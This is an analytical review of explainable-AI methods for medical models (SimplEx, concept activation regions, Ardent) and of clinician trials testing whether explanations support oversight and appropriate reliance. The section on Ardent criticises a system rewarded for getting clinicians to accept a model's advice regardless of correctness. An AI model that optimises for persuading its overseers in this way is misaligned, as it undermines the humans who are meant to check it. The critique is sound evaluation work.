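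Crabbé and colleagues call the two cases typical but do not report how often such a warning would be correct. False alarms could be common. If a model is right for 85% of patients and its errors fall at random, more than half of all five-patient explanations will include a patient it got wrong. The warning helps only if an error on a corpus patient makes an error on the new patient much more likely. They could have measured this across all their test patients. They also warn that their models are "only illustrative and should not be used in a medical context", because some tumour grades in the data contradicted the medical definition.

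### What ten clinicians thought

In an appendix, Crabbé and colleagues report showing ten clinicians a single explanation. The model predicted that a patient called Joe would die of prostate cancer. SimplEx represented him as 66% Bill, who had died of it, and 34% Max, who had survived. The clinicians rated five statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 as neutral.

| Statement | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
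|---|---|---|---|
| The values of the weights are important | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Giving every corpus patient the same weight loses valuable information | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| It is important to know which features make two patients more or less similar | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| It is important for clinicians to choose the corpus patients | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| If Bill had not died of his cancer, this would cast doubt on the prediction for Joe | 6 | 1 | 3 |

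Only the statement about features had clear support. The split over choosing the corpus is awkward for the lab, because this freedom is one of the main advantages it claims for SimplEx, and clinicians at van der Schaar's engagement sessions had asked for it. Crabbé and colleagues reply that the option has no downside, since a clinician who does not want to choose can use a sample of the training data. But the example of the imagined American doctor shows that the choice of corpus can matter a great deal, because the model's own American training data would have been the wrong choice for that British patient. The study also collected opinions about one example and did not test whether SimplEx helped anyone spot a wrong prediction.

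### Concepts as regions of latent space

To explain a prediction by a medical concept such as poor kidney function, the user supplies examples with and without the concept. The concept must also be deducible from the model's inputs, according to van der Schaar's slides.

Been Kim and colleagues had already developed a method of this kind, Concept Activation Vectors. It feeds both sets of examples into the network and fits a straight boundary between their latent representations. The boundary is a line if each representation has two numbers and a plane if it has three. The vector points at right angles to this boundary, towards the examples with the concept. If moving a patient's latent representation slightly in that direction raises the predicted risk, the prediction is sensitive to the concept.

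Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, object that a network need not put all examples of a concept on one side of a straight boundary. Their example is a network that distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose it places tigers near (0, 0), zebras near (1, 1), lions near (1, 0) and cows near (0, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but no straight line can separate the two striped animals from the two plain ones.

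Their method marks out a region instead, which can be curved or have several separate parts. For any latent representation h, it calculates:

density(h) = average closeness to examples with the concept − average closeness to examples without it

One measure of closeness is e^(−d²), where d is the distance between two representations. It equals 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With one example of each animal, a new animal at (0.1, 0) has an average closeness of 0.577 to the striped examples and 0.405 to the plain ones. Its density is the difference, 0.172, which is positive, so the animal counts as striped. In practice, a standard classifier called a support vector machine draws the boundary, because it does not need to compare each new case with every example.

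Crabbé and van der Schaar tested this on electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They trained a network only to classify heartbeats as normal or abnormal. Their concepts were types of abnormal heartbeat defined by cardiologists, such as premature ventricular beats. For each type, they used 200 examples with it and 200 without it. The regions recognised these types in new heartbeats more accurately than straight boundaries did. Crabbé and van der Schaar also scored how strongly the network associated each type with normal and abnormal heartbeats, and compared the scores with how often the type occurred in each class. The correlation was 0.99 for regions and 0.74 for vectors.

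The accuracy result is good evidence for curved boundaries, but the correlations do not compare regions and vectors fairly. The score for regions is the share of heartbeats in a class that fall inside the region, so any accurate detector will come close to the true share. The score for vectors is the share of heartbeats for which more of the concept would raise the prediction. A concept can be common without affecting the prediction, so this score need not match how often the concept occurs.

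### Does the model rely on the concept?

This distinction matters most for the paper's other medical test. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network on 171,942 American men to predict death from prostate cancer. Its inputs were age, a blood test, tumour stage and two Gleason scores, which pathologists give to tumour tissue. It was not given the grade from 1 to 5 that doctors use to judge how likely the cancer is to spread. A classifier could still recover each grade from the network's latent representations with 90% to 100% accuracy, and the network associated higher grades with higher mortality. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the network had implicitly discovered the grading system.

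The evidence is weaker than that, because a fixed rule turns Gleason scores into grades: 3 and 4 make grade 2, 4 and 3 make grade 3, and any pair that adds up to 8 makes grade 4. A classifier could therefore work out the grade from a network that only passed on the two scores, even if the network didn't use grades. The classifier also used a straight boundary, so the test does not show that curved regions help. A better test would compare men whose scores are 3 and 5 with men whose scores are 4 and 4. Both pairs make grade 4, so a network that used the grade would give these men similar predictions if their other features matched.

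Van der Schaar asks in her slides whether the prediction is sensitive to the grading system, but finding the grade in the latent representation does not answer this. An appendix to *Concept Activation Regions* describes a better measure, which takes the direction in which the concept's density rises fastest from a patient's position and checks whether the prediction also rises in that direction. The results for prostate cancer do not include this measure. A regulator would need it to find out whether poor kidney function raised the 61-year-old woman's predicted risk of a heart attack.

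*Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, 2023) describes concept-based methods as using a pre-defined set of concepts and a dataset labelled with them. A hospital that didn't think to test for the word "portable" on its X-rays would therefore not learn that its model relied on it. Labelling the examples also takes work. For handwritten digits, accuracy levelled off at about 200 examples with the concept and 200 without, and that many could be hard to find for a rare disease.

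Crabbé and van der Schaar reply that users can at least add concepts after training, while networks with built-in concepts require developers to know in advance which ones matter. But some of what a network learns may have no familiar name. They examined five concepts that a network had learned on its own from handwritten digits. Three matched a vertical line, a horizontal line and a loop, but the other two matched none of the four human concepts they tried.

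A concept's name can also be misleading. In a test on photographs of birds, the classifiers for breast colour sometimes relied on pixels outside the breast. Similarly, if the example patients with poor kidney function are mostly old, the region may represent age instead. Choosing patients of similar ages with and without poor kidney function would reduce this risk.

### Whether the explanations stay stable

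In *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) built a network whose prediction stays exactly the same when someone shifts a heartbeat recording in time. A faithful explanation of that prediction should then stay the same too, whether it consists of similar heartbeats or concepts. To test this, they scored each explanation method by the average similarity between its explanations before and after a shift, where 1 means no change.

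SimplEx, Concept Activation Vectors and Concept Activation Regions were stable only when they used a layer of the network whose representation stayed the same when the recording was shifted. At an earlier layer, where the representation changed with the shift, the explanations changed although the prediction did not. The version of SimplEx in its 2021 paper is less affected, because it uses the last layer before the output, which in this network does not change with shifts. For the other layers, Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest averaging the explanation over shifted copies of the recording, which makes it perfectly stable if the average includes every possible shift.

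The study does not cover tables of patient data like the prostate cancer records. These have no equivalent of shifting a recording, since changing a man's age would make the record describe a different patient. Stability is also only a minimum requirement, because a method that named the same corpus patient for everybody would get a perfect score. Crabbé and van der Schaar accept that a full evaluation needs other measures.

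Kumar (2026) writes in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that good measures of faithfulness for feature-based explanations have been challenging to develop. Building the explanation into the model may not be enough to make it faithful. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) note that networks trained explicitly to recognise concepts also seem to identify them from the wrong parts of an image.

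## Whether explanations help clinicians oversee a model

An explanation can be faithful and use familiar terms without improving a doctor's decisions. Van der Schaar wants clinicians to make the decisions themselves and use explanations to challenge the model. The van der Schaar Lab's post *Forging Human-Machine Partnerships* describes interpretability as the "key interface between human and machine". According to the post, research on explanations has mostly tried to help people understand, debug and trust models, but models should also learn from and about their users.

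In the lab's work on inverse decision modelling, researchers use a record of someone's decisions to infer what information that person looks for, what they believe and how new evidence changes their beliefs. If a hospital learned in this way that one of its doctors tends to dismiss high risk estimates for young patients, it could show that doctor more evidence in those cases.

Giving the doctor the final say does not guarantee oversight. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong, while the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. To support oversight, explanations have to help doctors reject wrong suggestions and still accept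 good ones, a behavior called appropriate reliance.

### What raises doctors' confidence

In *What is Interpretable?*, Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018) questioned the assumption that doctors will understand and trust a model once they see a list of features or a decision tree. They trained a neural network on records of 30,389 heart failure patients to predict death within a year. Its AUC was 0.725, compared with 0.693 for a risk score that clinicians already use. They built an online tool that presented evidence about the network in different sequences. The evidence included the training data, the network's accuracy and simpler models that approximated it. Users could also change a single patient's features to see how the predicted risk changed, and find out whether that patient had survived.

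Users rated their confidence in the network from 1 to 5, and a bandit algorithm used the ratings to choose which sequence to show next. Such algorithms are named after slot machines, because they balance repeating the option that has paid best with trying options that have had few chances. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard version of this algorithm, UCB1, shows the sequence with the highest score:

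score = average rating + √(2 × ln(all ratings so far) / ratings of this sequence)

Suppose there have been 40 ratings. One sequence has averaged 0.7 over 20 of them and another 0.6 over 10. Their scores are 1.31 and 1.46, so the algorithm shows the second one, whose average is less certain.

Fourteen doctors used the tool, and 30 machine learning experts predicted how confident the average doctor would be. Doctors gave four sequences higher ratings than the one the experts expected to produce the most confidence, which showed everything except how the team had built and trained the network. The longest sequence produced less confidence than shorter ones, perhaps because it overloaded the doctors. For single patients, being able to change the features raised doctors' confidence a good deal, while learning whether the patient had survived raised it only a little, the opposite of what the experts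 had predicted.

Lahav and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small for statistically significant results. A larger sample would still have measured the doctors' confidence, not whether they relied on the model appropriately. A patient's survival was the only evidence about that patient that could count against the prediction, yet it made little difference to the ratings. The doctors may have been right to discount it, since one outcome is weak evidence about the accuracy of a risk estimate. But an algorithm rewarded for confidence will favour whatever raises it, whether or not the confidence is justified.

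### Ardent: learning which explanations persuade

In *Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations*, Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023) measured what people decide instead of how confident they feel. Their system, Ardent, chooses which explanations to show when a person and a model disagree. It works as follows:

1. The person looks at the case and states an intended decision.
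2. The model recommends a decision.
3. Ardent shows one explanation of the recommendation, then another if the person wants it, and so on.
4. The person makes a final decision, which need not match either of the first two.
5. Ardent uses the final decision to update its estimates of which kinds of explanation persuade this person.

Chan and colleagues assume that each explanation changes the person's belief in each option in proportion to how strongly it supports that option:

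new belief ∝ old belief × persuasiveness of the explanation for that option

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 30% chance of needing treatment, and the model recommends it. If an explanation supports treatment four times as strongly as no treatment, the doctor's belief rises to (0.3 × 4) / (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1), or 63%. A second explanation that supports treatment twice as strongly as no treatment would raise it to 77%.

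Ardent has to estimate these strengths from final decisions alone. It keeps many complete sets of guesses, each with a weight. For each case, it draws one set at random, favouring those with more weight. It first shows the explanation that is most persuasive for the model's recommendation according to that set. After the person makes a final decision, Ardent gives more weight to the sets under which that decision was likely. Because the draw is random, Ardent sometimes tries explanations it has little evidence about.

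To test the system, Chan and colleagues asked 32 volunteers from their university to identify the objects in 70 low-resolution photographs. They chose many that people or neural networks find difficult. The study used five kinds of explanation, including maps of the important pixels and SimplEx's similar examples. The team randomly assigned each volunteer to see explanations chosen by Ardent, explanations in random order, or only the kind the volunteer had picked as a favourite at the start.

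| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Volunteers, before seeing the model's answer | 72.5% |
| Model alone | 50.0% |
| Volunteers with explanations in random order | 76.1% |
| Volunteers with their favourite kind of explanation | 75.7% |
| Volunteers with Ardent | 83.4% |

Volunteers with Ardent also looked at 31.4% fewer explanations. The volunteers' own choices of explanation helped them no more than a random order did, which casts some doubt on the lab's habit of asking clinicians which explanations they want.

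Ardent's stated aim conflicts with its formal objective. Chan and colleagues write that explanations should justify the model when it is right and expose nonsensical predictions when it is wrong. Yet they define success as the person's final decision matching the model's recommendation, and Ardent receives no information about which decision was correct. If heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, persuaded a doctor to accept good and bad advice alike, Ardent would learn to show heatmaps first. Chan and colleagues themselves criticise commercial recommender systems for steering people towards the option the model prefers.

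As a safeguard, they limit Ardent to established explanation methods, so that a nonsensical prediction should come with an explanation that looks nonsensical. This works only if the explanation is faithful and the doctor notices the problem. Their computer simulation could not test the safeguard because persuasion could do no harm in it. The simulated doctors never changed their minds about patients they already understood, and the only persuasive explanation favoured the correct treatment.

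The experiment with volunteers is more reassuring. The model was wrong about half the photographs, so volunteers who always followed it would have scored 50%. The actual volunteers scored 83.4%, so they must have been right about at least two thirds of the photographs that the model got wrong. However, the overall score does not show how often Ardent led someone to abandon a correct answer. No group saw the model's answer without an explanation, so some of the improvement over people working alone may have come from the answer itself.

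No clinicians took part, and the task differs from most clinical predictions because a person can check the model's answer directly, for example by looking again at a blurred photograph to see whether it shows a truck. A doctor cannot look at a patient to check a prediction that they will probably die within five years.

### The "false hope" objection

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, object to using explanations for decisions about individual patients. A doctor often cannot tell whether the explanation of a single prediction makes sense, and so falls back on intuition. If a heatmap highlights a diseased part of the lung, the doctor may assume that the model recognised the disease, when it responded to something else in the same place. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend instead that models be tested rigorously,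 both in the hospital that developed them and elsewhere, and warn against requiring explainability for clinical use.

Imrie and colleagues replied in 2023, agreeing with the warning and accepting that heatmaps have serious faults. They also pointed out that Ghassemi and colleagues think explanations can be extremely useful for studying a model's overall behaviour. The two sides therefore largely agree that explanations can help developers and auditors, and disagree mainly about whether they can help a doctor with an individual patient. As evidence that they can, Imrie and colleagues cited a tuberculosis study in which 10 of 13 physicians diagnosed chest X-rays more accurately with explainable AI than without it.

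In *CheXaid*, Rajpurkar, O'Connell and colleagues (2020) asked 13 South African physicians to diagnose tuberculosis in 114 patients with HIV. For a random half of the cases, each physician saw a heatmap and an algorithm's estimate of how likely tuberculosis was, on a five-step scale from very unlikely to very likely. For the other half, they saw neither. Average accuracy rose from 60% to 65% with the algorithm's help, but the estimate alone could have produced the whole improvement, so the study cannot support the claim that explanations help clinicians oversee a model.

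The algorithm alone was right in 79% of the cases in which physicians had its help, so they would have done much better by following it. Rajpurkar and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have distrusted the algorithm or been overconfident in their own diagnoses. A system like Ardent, which maximises acceptance, might have improved their accuracy. But if the algorithm had been less accurate than the physicians, Ardent would have caused the kind of harm that oversight is meant to prevent.

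Cinà, Röber and colleagues give a better answer to Ghassemi and colleagues in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022). They argue that the objection applies mainly to images, where a single pixel means nothing. Features in patient records, such as body mass index or blood glucose, have a clear meaning, and a doctor may be able to judge whether they are sensible grounds for a prediction. This favours van der Schaar, since many of her lab's models use such records. But the doctor still has to know whether the model relied on those features, and most of the trials with clinicians have used images.

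### What trials with clinicians have found

A trial of whether explanations support oversight has to compare advice alone with the same advice plus an explanation, and some of the advice has to be wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) used only cases in which the advice was correct, so clinicians could do best by accepting all of it.

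*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that met both conditions, with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, participants were right 73% of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when the advice included a heatmap.

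The team also showed everyone advice from a deliberately biased model. This lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, according to Healthcare Dive, and heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of them, which was not statistically significant. The heatmaps did show that the model was using irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Rudin conceded that an explainable model would have exposed the network that relied on the word "portable". A developer searching for faults might well notice such a problem, but clinicians concentrating on a diagnosis mostly did not notice it or did not act on it.

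Van der Schaar could answer that heatmaps are only one kind of explanation and that her lab has long called for others. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested a kind closer to SimplEx in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. They worked first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation that compared parts of the image with parts of earlier scans.

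The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw an explanation. The second fall was not statistically significant. Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate when clinicians relied on a model estimate that was closer to the true age than their own, or did not rely on one that was further away. Explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance from 65.8% to 69.2%, which was not significant either. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

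Participants also varied widely around the average. Some became less accurate with explanations. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to have improved, which gives some support to Ardent's idea of fitting explanations to the person. But across the whole group, explanations slightly raised participants' confidence in their own estimates, so confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy.

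Larger studies have found small benefits or none. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with a model's predictions and 82.7% when explanations were added. The score is the average of their accuracy on patients with melanoma and on patients without it. The difference was statistically significant, but 20 dermatologists got worse while 34 improved. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap added, but the gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rates only eight of its 51 studies as at low risk of bias.

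Explanations written by language models have not clearly done better. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes how Xu and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of support for diagnosing skin disease: a prediction with the model's confidence, either alone or with similar images, a heatmap or a written explanation. Digital Health Insights reports that clinicians' accuracy improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with the written explanation, though the difference was not significant. Clinicians were much better than lay people at resisting explanations that conflicted with their own judgement. That helps when the model is wrong, but it could also lead them to reject good advice.

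Some evidence does suggest that explanations can help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. In one of these, researchers varied whether the advice was correct, and explanations helped clinicians accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. But three of the 11 also reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

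### Explanations that a doctor can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a reason for these mixed results. It argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. If software highlights a path out of a maze, a person can quickly confirm that the path works by following it. A list of the features that most influenced a model's answer usually gives a person no way to check whether the answer is right.

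Fok and Weld list 29 experiments, few of them medical. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in each of these the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In three others, the pair also did better than either alone, but they did so even without explanations. The remaining 21 showed no such gain. This pattern fits Fok and Weld's theory, although they themselves judged which explanations allowed verification. The theory may also explain Ardent's success with photographs, which volunteers could check by looking again.

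In medicine, the faithfulness of an explanation can matter to individual decisions, although on this view it is "largely irrelevant" to them. The surgeon in the transplant example cannot verify when the patient will die, but can recognise the mistyped blood result behind the prediction and so set the prediction aside. This works only if the explanation is faithful, because a method that wrongly named another feature would leave the error hidden. Explanations may therefore be most useful for catching faulty inputs, which Jabbour's trial did not test with its biased model.

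Doctors also need the means to act on what they find. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites work arguing that clinicians who are present can provide oversight only if they also have knowledge, room to think, authority over the decision and a real opportunity to intervene. An explanation can provide some of the knowledge, but a hospital has to provide everything else.

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026) recommends that hospitals record the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then count how often decisions changed from correct to wrong and from wrong to correct. Ardent already goes through these three steps with every case. If its designers added the confirmed diagnosis, they could reward Ardent when the final decision is correct instead of when the clinician accepts its advice. A biopsy can provide that diagnosis within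 days, but for a prediction of ten-year survival they would have to train Ardent on doctors' decisions about past patients whose outcomes are already known.
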